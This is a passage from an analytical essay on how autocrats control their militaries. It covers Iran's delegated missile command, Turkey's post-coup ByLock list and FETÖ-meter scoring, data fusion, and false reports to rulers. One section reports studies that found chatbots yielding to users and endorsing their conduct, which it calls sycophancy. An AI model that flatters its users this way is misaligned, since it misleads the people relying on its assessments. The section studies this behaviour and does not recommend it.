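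Andrei Lankov, a North Korea specialist quoted in several of these reports, thinks Kim took a lesson from Iran, where American and Israeli strikes had just killed much of the leadership. After watching Saddam's centralized army collapse in 2003, General Mohammad Jafari of Iran's Revolutionary Guards introduced "mosaic defence" in 2005, a doctrine of regional units that can fight without orders from above, according to Small Wars Journal. Around 2009 the Guards gave each of Iran's 31 provinces its own headquarters and chain of command, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL writes. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence institute, adds that the provincial commands reportedly have their own missiles and drones.

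The wars of 2025 and 2026 tested this delegation. On one Friday in June 2025, Israel killed the heads of Iran's armed forces, the Revolutionary Guards and the Guards' Aerospace Force, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel that night, according to Dunya News' *Khamenei appoints Brigadier General Majid Mousavi as commander of IRGC Air Force*. The launch proves little about delegation, because Khamenei was alive and could give the order.

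The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Mohammad Pakpour. The next day Foreign Minister Abbas Araqchi told Al Jazeera that military units were "somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance. Unnamed senior sources said the Guards had already given authority to officers two or three ranks below the top commanders. According to the magazine The Truth International, Deputy Defence Minister Reza Talaeinik said each commander had named successors.

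Araqchi had a motive to say this, since it distanced the government from missiles that hit neighbouring countries. The story of the lower-ranking officers appeared in several outlets but seems to come from one set of anonymous sources. Public accounts also do not make clear whether a provincial commander could fire the Aerospace Force's long-range missiles. Iran fairly clearly prepared its units to fight without contact with Tehran, but which weapons this covered is not well established.

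Delegating can be very risky even if each officer is careful. Suppose each of 31 commands has a 1 percent chance per week of hitting something its leaders would have spared. The chance that at least one does so is 27 percent in a week and 83 percent over a 40-day war. On 4 March Iran fired on Turkey, a member of NATO. Kasra Aarabi, who researches the Guards at the advocacy group United Against Nuclear Iran, saw increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf as a possible sign that command was breaking down. Aaj News' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say* notes that the attacks may also have been deliberate.

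Tehran then moved to restore central control. In May, Aerospace Force commander Majid Mousavi posted that his missiles and drones were "awaiting the order to fire". In August the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, ordered the general staff and the wartime headquarters to finish merging, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026). The institute thinks the merger was meant to speed up decisions and improve coordination between the Guards and the regular army.

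Mojtaba may not be the one who gained control. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* reports that Ahmad Vahidi led the Guards in practice from the first day of the war and oversaw their missile and drone attacks. In August Mojtaba formally appointed him and several other commanders, but the institute could not independently confirm that Mojtaba had made these decisions himself. The Guards kept firing missiles after the leaders died and came out of the war with more say over who rules, so the guardianship dilemma applies to loyalist forces too.

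### Where drones fit

Control of long-range attack drones has largely followed the same pattern as control of missiles. Iran keeps both in the same force, and in Iraq it has reportedly shortened the chain of command further. US-funded Arabic-language media described Guard-run cells of five to ten Iraqi militiamen who launch drones at neighbouring countries. Their unnamed sources said the cells bypass the militias' leaders and report directly to the head of the Guards' advisory mission in Iraq.

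Small drones fit the pattern badly because they are cheap, need thousands of operators close to the front, and can reach a ruler who appears in public. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela while he was speaking at a military parade in Caracas. Ukraine created a separate drone service in 2024 and Russia announced one in 2025, but both were fighting a war that uses enormous numbers of drones, which is enough to explain the new services without fear of a coup. Ordinary battalions on both sides still fly their own drones. A ruler worried about his officers would have more reason to keep small drones in a depot, like live ammunition, when a battalion is near the capital than to create a separate service for them.

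## Digital surveillance of officers and its use in purges

A ruler who wants loyalists in charge of his missiles or palace guard first has to find out who is loyal. For most of the twentieth century, rulers relied on people to tell them. The Bolsheviks attached political commissars to the Red Army in 1918 because many of its commanders had served the tsar, and commissars had to countersign the commanders' orders. Stalin brought back this dual command in 1937 while purging the officer corps, dropped it in 1940, restored it after the German invasion of 1941 and ended it in 1942. Commissars made plots harder to organize, but they also slowed decisions in battle.

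Informers were a quieter way to watch officers. The Soviet secret police had special departments inside army units, which recruited soldiers as informers and reported to their own superiors, bypassing the commander. East Germany's Stasi ran a similar department in its army, and Saddam Hussein also used the competing security services that Quinlivan lists. But an informer may want his commander's job, and one who never reports anything looks lazy or complicit, so rulers also heard about plots that didn't exist. Bank records and phone logs seem to avoid this problem, because they exist before anybody has a motive to lie. Turkey relied on such records on a very large scale after the 2016 coup attempt.

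### The ByLock list

Turkut and Yıldız (2021) report in *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* that the Turkish military later counted 8,651 participants in the coup attempt of 15 July 2016, about 1.5 percent of its personnel, and that roughly a third were private soldiers or cadets. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in the United States who had once been Erdoğan's ally. The government calls Gülen's movement FETÖ, short for Fethullahist Terrorist Organization. The movement denies any part in the attempt.

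The authorities' best-known evidence of membership was ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) explains how they turned it into a list of names:

1. In early 2016 the Turkish intelligence service, MİT, got into ByLock's main server in Lithuania. It found 215,092 registered users, who had not had to give their names.
2. MİT identified the nine internet addresses that the server used.
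3. Investigators searched the connection logs of Turkish phone and internet companies for subscribers who had contacted those addresses. This worked only when users had not hidden their own address.
4. By March 2017 MİT had a list of 129,862 users.

In December 2017 the authorities removed 11,480 people from the list, almost 9 percent of the March total. A trap app called Purple Brain had connected their phones to the ByLock server without their knowledge.

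MİT argued that only members of the movement used ByLock. Nobody had promoted the app commercially, users could contact each other only after exchanging codes, and nearly all of the messages that MİT decrypted concerned the movement. But anybody could download ByLock from Google's app store for about two years. Turkish police reported that 5,922 of 8,723 people charged with belonging to a secret network inside law enforcement had used it. This suggests a connection, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because ByLock use may have been one of the reasons for charging them.

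A completely accurate list of ByLock users would still have been a list of sympathizers, most of whom had nothing to do with the coup. Even if all 8,651 participants had used the app, they would have made up only about 4 percent of its registered users.

### What the European court held

Yüksel Yalçınkaya was a schoolteacher in Kayseri, not an officer. In 2017 a court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison for membership of an armed terrorist organization, mainly because he was on the ByLock list. He said he had never heard of the app. The police did not finish their detailed report on his account until October 2020. The account had six contacts and had sent one message, "Hello, I am Yüksel Yalçınkaya". It had received one message, "Hello teacher", and some forwarded emails, many of them sympathetic to the movement.

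The European Court of Human Rights' press release *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) sets out three violations. The judges found by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had punished Yalçınkaya without a proper basis in law. Turkish law required proof that he knew of the organization's criminal aims and shared them, but the Turkish courts had treated use of the app as membership, which created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt". The judges found by 16 votes to 1 that the trial was unfair, because he never saw the raw data about him and the Turkish courts ignored his request for an independent examination of it. They also found unanimously that Turkey had violated his freedom of association by using his membership of a lawful trade union and association against him.

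About 8,500 similar complaints were pending at the time. Euronews (2023) reported that the Turkish justice minister called the ruling unacceptable because Turkish courts at every level had found the evidence sufficient. The European court applied the same reasoning to 239 applicants in 2025 and to 893 more cases in June 2026, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws*.

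All of this concerns criminal convictions, but a state can also dismiss an officer without convicting him. The court did not send its main test case on the post-coup dismissals to the Turkish government for comment until June 2026.

### The FETÖ-meter

For the armed forces, the authorities used a separate tool, a spreadsheet known as the FETÖ-meter. Cihat Yaycı, a rear admiral who headed the navy's personnel department, designed it to find secret Gülen supporters among serving and retired officers. Turkut and Yıldız cite the state news agency's report that it profiled at least 810,000 people. Yaycı's unit collected data from sixteen ministries and twenty-five other institutions, including nineteen million lines of banking records and the call and internet records of about a million phone numbers.

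Each officer received points for facts about himself and his family. These are some of the entries on a points card that a pro-government journalist published in 2018 and Yaycı later confirmed:

| Fact about the officer | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Used or downloaded ByLock | 4.0 |
| Gave money to an organization later closed by decree | 3.0 |
| Conduct during the coup attempt, from mere suspicion to direct participation | 1.8–3.0 |
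| Has a relative whom the state dismissed by decree | 0.05–2.5 |
| Trained as a general staff officer | 0.15–0.7 |
| Received high evaluations from superiors | 0.2–0.6 |
| Asked to retire or resign between July 2016 and March 2017 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Served at NATO, as an attaché or in another post abroad | 0.1–0.3 |
| Divorced in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |

Downloading an app added more to an officer's score than taking part in the coup. Officers with less than 1 point stayed under observation, those with at least 1 point faced a thorough investigation, those with at least 2 faced suspension or dismissal, and those with 3 or more faced certain dismissal.

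The card also counted professional success against an officer. There was some logic to this, since the authorities suspected the movement of having spent years getting its members into good posts. An officer with excellent evaluations (0.6), high grades at military school (0.2), an early promotion (0.3), staff training (0.7) and a NATO post (0.3) would score 2.1 if the points are simply added, enough for suspension or dismissal without any link to the movement. With the lowest value for each entry he would score only 0.65, so a great deal depended on the person assigning the points. The journalist who published the card wrote that a score of zero was almost impossible, and that even an officer with zero would face investigation.

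The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on* reports that the armed forces expelled 26,206 members, about three times the number who took part in the coup attempt. They included 150 of the 326 generals and admirals. The centre is sympathetic to the Gülen movement, but its total is close to an earlier Defence Ministry count of 24,256, which included 150 generals and 10,528 commissioned officers, according to Duvar English's *Over 24,000 personnel dismissed from Turkish military since failed coup attempt*.

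It is less clear how many of these people lost their posts because of the spreadsheet. Turkut and Yıldız write that all of them did, but their evidence is mainly interviews with ten former naval officers who fled abroad. The military analyst Metin Gurcan lists four major purges between 27 July and 7 September 2016, before Yaycı's unit officially began work on 11 September, so the claim can hold only if the lists were older than the unit. Yaycı said he had started work on the system seven or eight years before the coup attempt, and an interviewee who had worked in the unit said it built on existing lists.

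### Nineteen plotters and 999 others

A more accurate test would still flag mostly loyal officers, as the monitoring software in the earlier example did. Suppose an army has 20,000 officers, of whom 20 are plotting, and a test correctly identifies 95 percent of plotters and 95 percent of loyal officers. It would flag 19 plotters and 999 loyal officers, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged officers would be plotting. Nobody has shown that any loyalty test is this accurate.

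Testing the people on the list again, with fresh evidence and the same accuracy, would leave about 18 plotters and 50 loyal officers, and a third such test would leave about 17 plotters and 2 or 3 loyal officers. These figures hold only if the tests make independent mistakes. A devout Turkish family might have had an account at Bank Asya, a child at a Gülen school and a subscription to a Gülen newspaper, all for the same innocent reason, so checking all three would add little to checking one.

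A ruler may still dismiss everyone on the list, which would remove 5 percent of his officers and leave only one plotter in the army. This makes sense if he would rather lose 53 loyal officers than keep one plotter (999 loyal officers on the list divided by 19 plotters), and a ruler who expects to die in a successful coup might accept far greater losses. He may also not regard the 999 dismissals as mistakes. An officer with foreign friends and a career made without the ruler's help may be innocent of plotting, but dismissing him lets the ruler give his post to someone more dependent on him. The analysts who draw up the list have little reason to shorten it, because they risk more by clearing a plotter than by condemning a loyal officer.

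Turkey set up a commission to hear appeals from dismissed public servants of all kinds. It reinstated 17,960 of 127,292 applicants, or 14 percent. The president or his ministers chose most of its seven members, so the true share of mistaken dismissals is probably higher.

### When dictators purge

Turkey's first big military purge came twelve days after the coup attempt failed. The political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth argues that rulers usually purge when a coup is unlikely. Officers who see a purge coming have a reason to act before it weakens them. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his powerful army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army overthrew Sharif within seventeen hours.

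Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, models purges over two periods, with officers comparing their chance of a successful coup now with their chance after a purge. Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance today but 50 percent next year if the ruler did nothing. He can purge enough officers to bring next year's chance down to 20 percent without giving them a reason to strike now. If the chance would be 50 percent in both years, any purge makes it better for them to strike at once. The safest time to purge is therefore when the officers are weak but likely to recover.

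Sudduth tested whether leaders purge more when a coup is unlikely, using data on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. The risk should be low just after a successful coup, because few officers will join a second one so soon. As the model predicts, leaders who took power in a coup were unlikely to fall to another in their first years, and they purged the most during those years. Leaders who came to power in other ways purged the least at the start. The data come largely from news reports, so they probably miss quiet removals, and Sudduth had to judge from the reports whether each dismissal was political.

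A failed coup may create the same kind of opportunity, since the plotters are in prison and the remaining officers don't know whom to trust. The author, writing as Koga, made this argument in an earlier dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*. Turkey fits the argument well, but one case is weak support.

Digital records help rulers purge officers mainly by saving time. A ruler who has to wait two years for informers' reports may miss the period when a purge is safe, but one who already holds a list can act within days. MİT, Turkey's intelligence agency, had been sharing its data on the ByLock messaging app with other Turkish agencies since May 2016. In Sudduth's model, monitoring that makes coups permanently harder doesn't make a purge safer. If it halves the chance of success both now and later, officers weighing a coup now against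 a coup later face the same comparison as before.

### What is known about China

China's military still relies heavily on people, including political commissars and discipline inspectors, to watch its officers. The inspectors' reach has grown under Xi Jinping, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Latest PLA Anti-Corruption Campaign Enhances Xi Jinping's Control Over the Military*. New rules on party inspections in the armed forces took effect in February 2025, but their full text is not public, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #2* (2025). Party rules also require senior officials to report their property and foreign travel. There is little public evidence about whether software checks officers' bank accounts or trips against these reports.

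The International Business Times' *Chinese military developing software to tip off authorities* describes software that China's missile force was testing on its members' phones. It blocked some websites, limited when people could communicate, tracked their location and raised an alarm when they used sensitive words. The military could install it remotely. Its stated purpose was to stop leaks, which is plausible because the military had worried about personal phones and secrecy since at least 2008.

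Liu Dadong, a software engineer who left China for the United States in 2019, described a more intrusive system. According to Chinascope's *Ex-Engineer Details Chinese Navy's Soldier Monitoring App*, he said that his company developed an app in 2017 for a navy contract bid, and that it recorded soldiers' calls, typing, photos, browsing and movements and sent everything to a central server in real time. Nobody has independently confirmed his account.

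The best-known Chinese "loyalty test" is thinly documented. In mid-2022 a research centre in Hefei posted, and later deleted, a video about a device that it said could gauge party members' loyalty. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* describes facial scans combined with a polygraph. Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge 'Loyalty' of Party Members*, relaying a report in The Times, mentions facial expressions and brain waves, and says the centre had monitored 43 party members on its own research team. Both accounts go back to the same deleted post. The subjects were not military officers, and the device seems to have measured their attention to political lessons.

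### Screening in the United States

The United States also watches its officers electronically, but mainly to catch spies, leakers and people who might turn violent. After a soldier gave hundreds of thousands of secret documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered agencies in 2011 to set up insider-threat programmes, which monitor activity on classified networks. The Pentagon has since moved its clearance holders to continuous vetting, in which software searches criminal, financial and other records for warning signs.

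This system has the same base-rate problem, but an alert normally leads to an investigation before any punishment. An officer who may lose his clearance receives written reasons and can reply and appeal. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies may keep about how people use their right to free speech. But since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have mostly refused to review the merits of clearance decisions, which weakens these limits. An administration that wanted to test personal loyalty would face most of its obstacles inside the executive branch, which it runs.

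In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Elon Musk's government efficiency team was using AI at the Environmental Protection Agency to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions. The report concerned civilian officials, and there is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a government using AI to judge the loyalty of its military officers.

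### How officers adapt

Plotters can leave a channel once they suspect it is monitored. ByLock disappeared from the app stores in early 2016, and Yalçınkaya's account last connected that January. By the night of the coup attempt, the authorities had held the server data for months, but this did not prevent the attempt. The ByLock list recorded an older network that the movement had largely stopped using, and a group of the plotters coordinated on WhatsApp.

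Scoring systems also tend to be designed to detect the previous conspiracy. The FETÖ-meter gave points for links to Gülen schools or a Gülen-linked bank, and for entering military school between 2003 and 2013. Officers from any other faction would score low on these entries, however dangerous they were. Yaycı chose some of his staff from among officers whom the state had prosecuted a few years earlier over alleged coup plans, in cases that later collapsed. Many of these officers blamed the Gülen movement for their trials, so old grudges influenced the new system, as they do informers' reports. Machine learning would not remove that influence, because a model needs examples of disloyal officers to learn from, and in Turkey these would be the people whom the earlier lists had condemned.

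Loyal officers had few safe choices. Asking to retire added points to an officer's score, and so did having a relative in trouble. If the state had dismissed his brother, an officer could receive up to 2.5 points for that alone, enough for his own suspension or dismissal. That could then add points to his other relatives' scores. Officers therefore had reason to avoid anyone who might be under suspicion, including colleagues they needed to work with. As in the earlier coup model, officers who expect ruin whatever they do have less to lose by plotting.

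The vacant posts went to officers untested in war or senior command. A spreadsheet that penalizes high evaluations, staff training and service at NATO favours officers with thin records and empties the posts that most need experience. A purge's effect on a ruler's foreign policy is uncertain. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, argues that a purge can remove obstacles to war or quietly damage the army that would have to fight it.

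Promotion did not protect officers from removal either. Five of the ten people Turkut and Yıldız interviewed had received a promotion or an important post after the coup attempt, and the navy dismissed them anyway. Yaycı became the navy's chief of staff, but Erdoğan removed him from that post in May 2020, and he resigned from the armed forces a few days later.

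## What the ruler is told: false reports and AI data fusion

Officers who have watched a purge become careful about what they report. A brigade commander who admits that a third of his tanks don't run may look like a saboteur. If he writes that they all run, nobody may find out until there is a war. Subordinates tell a ruler less of the truth the more they fear him, which is the dictator's information problem. It is much older than computers. Stalin and Hitler both gave orders based on false information about the front.

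The standard account of this problem is *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter about popular support by the economist Ronald Wintrobe. A dictator can command worship, but he can't tell whether people mean it. Wintrobe's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. Wintrobe argued that as a ruler becomes more frightening, he learns less about what people think and so has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe (2001) adds that repression alone is therefore not enough to keep a dictator in power.

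Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, agree that repression hides discontent but question whether this makes a ruler less secure. In their model, people always cheer a popular ruler and sometimes cheer an unpopular one out of fear. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he is popular. If crowds would cheer an unpopular ruler 20 percent of the time, hearing cheers should raise his estimate to 77 percent. If they would cheer him 90 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 43 percent. But a very repressive ruler can easily call out his security forces whenever he is in doubt, so he survives without knowing whether he is popular. In the model, a ruler loses power only at moderate levels of repression, where he gambles that the cheers are sincere. Their example is Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, who addressed a crowd in Bucharest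 in late 1989, heard jeers, and was dead within four days.

An army's false reports about its own strength are harder to guard against than false reports about a coup plot. A ruler can call out the palace guard without knowing whether there is a plot, but he has no similar precaution against a tank division that lacks most of its reported strength.

### Advisers who know less

A ruler may not want an able adviser, even one who could sort true reports from false ones, because an adviser who is good at judging situations is also good at judging which plots will succeed. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin made this argument in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which Gehlbach credits as the first model of the choice between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

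In a simplified version, plotters ask the ruler's adviser to join them. Half the plots have an 80 percent chance of success and the other half have 20 percent. Success is worth 1 to the adviser, failure is worth −1, and staying loyal is worth 0.2. An able adviser can tell the plots apart, so he joins the strong ones, which are worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to him on average, and refuses the weak ones. A dull adviser sees only an average chance of 50 percent, which is worth 0, so he always stays loyal. The ruler is safer with the dull adviser, but that adviser is also worse at spotting a false report.

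Sonin called the original model a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), and it can't predict how any particular ruler will choose. He and Egorov later extended the idea in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* They argue that repression lowers the immediate threat to a ruler but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he puts more weight on loyalty and a disastrous decision becomes more likely. They stress that subordinates in such regimes who know better cannot stop the decision.

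### Ten frightened reports

Fear makes officers' reports less informative. Suppose a ruler thinks there is an even chance that a division is ready for war, and he asks ten of its officers. Because they are frightened, each reports "ready" 95 percent of the time when the division is ready and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each "ready" multiplies the odds that the division is ready by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Ten of them multiply the odds by about 1.72, which raises the ruler's belief from 50 percent to about 63 percent.

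An honest officer reports "ready" 95 percent of the time when the division is ready, but only 20 percent of the time when it isn't. His report multiplies the odds that the division is ready by 4.75, which raises the ruler's belief from 50 percent to about 83 percent. It would take 29 frightened officers, each deciding independently what to write, to raise it as much. If they all copy the chief of staff, their reports count as only one, and the ruler's belief barely changes.

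Bad news from the same frightened officers is more informative. They report "not ready" 5 percent of the time when the division is ready and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, so one such report halves the odds that the division is ready, which outweighs all ten good reports. A ruler who punishes an officer for sending one loses the most useful kind of message he was likely to get.

### How data fusion works

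Data fusion is software that combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. The American military's Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta are well-known examples. A ruler's staff might use such a system to find out whether a battalion with 31 tanks can fight:

1. **Collection.** The system takes in satellite images of the barracks, drone video, engine data from the tanks, fuel records and the commander's readiness report.
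2. **Matching.** The software works out which reports describe the same object. If a satellite photographs a tank at noon and a drone films one a kilometre away an hour later, the software has to decide whether there is one tank or two. It can check whether a single tank could have covered the distance.
3. **Confidence scores.** The software gives each conclusion a probability, which depends on how reliable it takes each source to be.
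4. **Ranking.** It sorts the results so that the staff see perhaps twenty items out of nine hundred. Somebody has decided beforehand what counts as important.
5. **Display.** The results appear as symbols on a map. The battalion might be green if the system puts its chance of being ready above 80 percent, and yellow if not.

Reports distorted by fear do most of their harm when the software calculates the confidence scores. If it assumes the ten officers in the example are honest, it multiplies the odds of "ready" by 4.75 once for each officer and gets 5.8 million to one. The correct probability, given the reports, is 63 percent. To correct for this, the software needs to know roughly how often each officer lies. It could estimate this by comparing past reports with what inspectors later found, but only if the inspectors are honest.

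Inputs differ a good deal in how far they depend on the people whom the ruler distrusts:

| Input | Bypasses the unit's officers? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Yes | Decoys and cloud; a parked tank may have no working engine |
| Drone video | Yes, if another unit flies the drone | The operator chooses where to point the camera |
| Engine and position data | Mostly | Mechanics can unplug a sensor or leave an engine idling |
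| Fuel and ammunition stocks | Partly, since depots record what they issue | Clerks report what the unit used and what still works |
| Training and readiness | No | The commander writes the report on his own performance |
| Morale | No | Soldiers know who is asking |

### What the software can fix

The optimistic case for rulers is that AI finally lets them use all the information they collect. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, quotes the historian Yuval Harari, who argued that dictators' wish to concentrate all information in one place, a handicap in the twentieth century, "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century".

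The optimists have a good argument when it comes to armies. If an engine sensor is as reliable as the honest officer, it is worth as much as 29 frightened officers. Software can also show the palace a battalion's original report. If a report passes through four levels of command, and each has a 30 percent chance of softening bad news, only 24 percent of bad news arrives intact. Sending the original removes those four chances, but the battalion commander may still be afraid to report bad news.

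Cross-checking can make officers' reports more honest. Suppose the ten officers know that the system compares their reports with engine data, and the chance of a false "ready" falls from 90 to 50 percent. Ten "ready" reports would then justify 99.8 percent confidence in readiness, up from 63 percent, even though officers would still often lie.

Software may also spare a ruler the risk that an able adviser will choose the right moment to betray him. A program has no career to advance under the next ruler, so he can use the best one available, though he still has to worry about the engineers who run it.

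Some research on civilian surveillance supports part of the optimistic case. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) found in *AI-tocracy* that China's automated censorship differs noticeably from human censors' decisions but is good at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Sorting is much of what a fusion system does. Such systems work best on questions like where a tank is and whether it runs. They work less well on whether its crew would fight, because the evidence for that comes almost entirely from people.

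### What fear does to the data

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI may make dictators' information worse. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties complain when a government or its software gets something wrong. An autocracy has few such critics, so a system that learns from official data can present the leader's own assumptions to him as findings. They cite the start of the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of officials withholding data. China had built an internet-based system for reporting diseases after the 2003 SARS epidemic, but when a new illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities didn't use it and punished the doctor who raised the alarm. Because the cases weren't in the system, a better algorithm in Beijing would not have helped.

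Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, using a political sensitivity model that a Chinese company used. He then tested how well AI could learn to recognize sensitive posts. People who expect censorship avoid writing such posts, so the AI has few examples to learn from. More Weibo data barely improved accuracy, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

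According to Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the AI's accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises, when a ruler most needs it. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang doubts that better algorithms or more computing power can solve this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that foreign data is only a partial substitute for domestic data, because the coded language people use on Chinese platforms may not appear on Western ones.

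Yang studied the censorship of citizens, so applying the findings to armies is an inference, and the problem affects some inputs more than others. A program that predicts breakdowns can learn from any army's tanks, because engines wear out in the same way under every form of government. But a program meant to detect disloyalty or low morale in officers' messages has to learn from officers who know that their messages are being read. Officers also have no uncensored forum abroad where thousands of them write what they think of their commanders. Yang's result with Twitter does suggest that general language models trained on text from the open internet may have less of this problem than models built only on domestic data.

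### Data and judgment

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studies military technology, has a broader reason for doubt. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* he divides decision-making into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI automates prediction, which here means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters. For example, a program can forecast rain, but whether you take an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

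Lindsay argues that as prediction becomes easier, good data and good judgment become more valuable. Companies can get both because laws, technical standards and contracts keep their surroundings fairly stable. In war, both are harder to get because enemies deceive each other, there are few past wars to learn from, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay recalls that the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme, objecting that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work.

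Lindsay thinks military information systems work well on stable problems for which an organization has settled procedures. Tracking one's own trucks and depots in peacetime is a problem of this kind, unlike finding an enemy who is trying to hide. If Lindsay is right, a ruler's fusion system will show him his own army more clearly than the enemy's, which suits a ruler who is more afraid of his officers than of the enemy.

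Coup-proofing degrades a ruler's data on his own army. Data fusion requires units to report in the same format and agencies to share their files. A ruler who forbids neighbouring units to exchange reports and keeps several security services as rivals has deliberately divided this information. To fuse it, he must bring it together in one place, which gives the service that runs that place an advantage over the others.

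Lindsay wrote when chatbots were new, and he listed common sense and long chains of reasoning among the things machine learning handled badly. Newer models are much better at both, so that part of his argument is weaker now. But a more capable model still can't supply a fuel count that a clerk never entered, or decide how many soldiers' lives a city is worth.

### Software that agrees with its user

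Language models can be a new source of flattery. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It arises partly because developers often train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

Researchers have measured how often chatbots tell users what they want to hear. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three chatbots questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. The chatbots gave way in 58 percent of cases, and in about 15 percent of cases this led them to a wrong answer. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving somebody. People also trusted the flattering answers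 more and were more willing to use those models again. These tests covered models from 2024 and 2025, and none involved military decisions, so the rates in a command system could be quite different. The preference for flattering answers is the more worrying result here, because a ruler chooses his own software and may pick a system that flatters him.

Suppose a system endorses a ruler's plan 95 percent of the time when the plan is good and 60 percent of the time when it is bad. If the ruler initially thinks the plan is as likely to be good as bad, an endorsement should raise his confidence that it is good only to 61 percent. Asking the system ten times adds very little, because the same model tends to make the same mistake each time. Ten officers might disagree with each other, but a system that writes ten staff assessments in a minute can give the ruler the impression of a consensus.

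*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu) describes a 2026 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. The article warned that AI could create "information cocoons" by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, so that a commander's existing plan appears correct. It named command, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk, and described the dangers there as far greater than in daily life.

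A commander can reduce the problem by asking neutral questions and not revealing which plan he prefers. A dictator will find this difficult because his preferences are usually public. His staff know them when they choose what data to load, and the documents the system searches may include speeches in which he stated them.

### Who sets the thresholds, and who corrects them

Any system that sorts things by probability needs a cut-off. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call choosing this cut-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low cut-off produces false alarms, and a high one misses real threats. They expect regimes to swing between the two, tightening after a scare and loosening after a backlash. Their main example is China's control of its population during the pandemic, but an invasion alarm has the same problem.

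The cut-off also determines what the ruler sees when no alarm sounds. On the fusion system's map, the division with ten reports written out of fear is at 63 percent, which appears yellow if the threshold for green is 80 percent and green if somebody lowers it to 60. An officer who wants to please the ruler can change the colour of the whole front by moving the threshold, without falsifying any report. Others may change the output directly. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials adjust the inputs, reporting fewer incidents when leaders want stability and more threats when leaders want vigilance.

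Analysts who work with the system every day are the most likely to notice such errors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. In a frightened army, analysts may instead learn from experience to keep quiet. Suppose an analyst gains 1 if he corrects the map and turns out to be right, and loses 20 if he turns out to be wrong. He will speak up only if he is more than about 95 percent sure. If he stood to lose only 1, he would speak up whenever he was more than 50 percent sure. Speaking up is even riskier when the map agrees with what the ruler has said, because correcting the software then means contradicting him.

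Showing the map to more people would help catch errors. A battalion commander might know, for example, that a bridge shown as open collapsed last week. But the same map would show him where the loyal units are and how ready they are to respond. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, the opposition sees the same signals as the ruler and uses them to decide when to strike. A ruler who fears a coup will therefore probably show the full map only to a few trusted people in the capital, who are unlikely to know about the bridge.

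## When the ruler commands in person: Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein

A ruler who doubts his officers' reports may come to doubt their decisions too, and some rulers, including Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein, have taken command themselves in long wars. Hitler tightened his control until the end, while Stalin and Saddam loosened theirs partway through, and their armies then fought better. Fear of a coup only partly explains what the three men did, but their wars are good evidence of the harm personal command can do.

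### Hitler takes over the army

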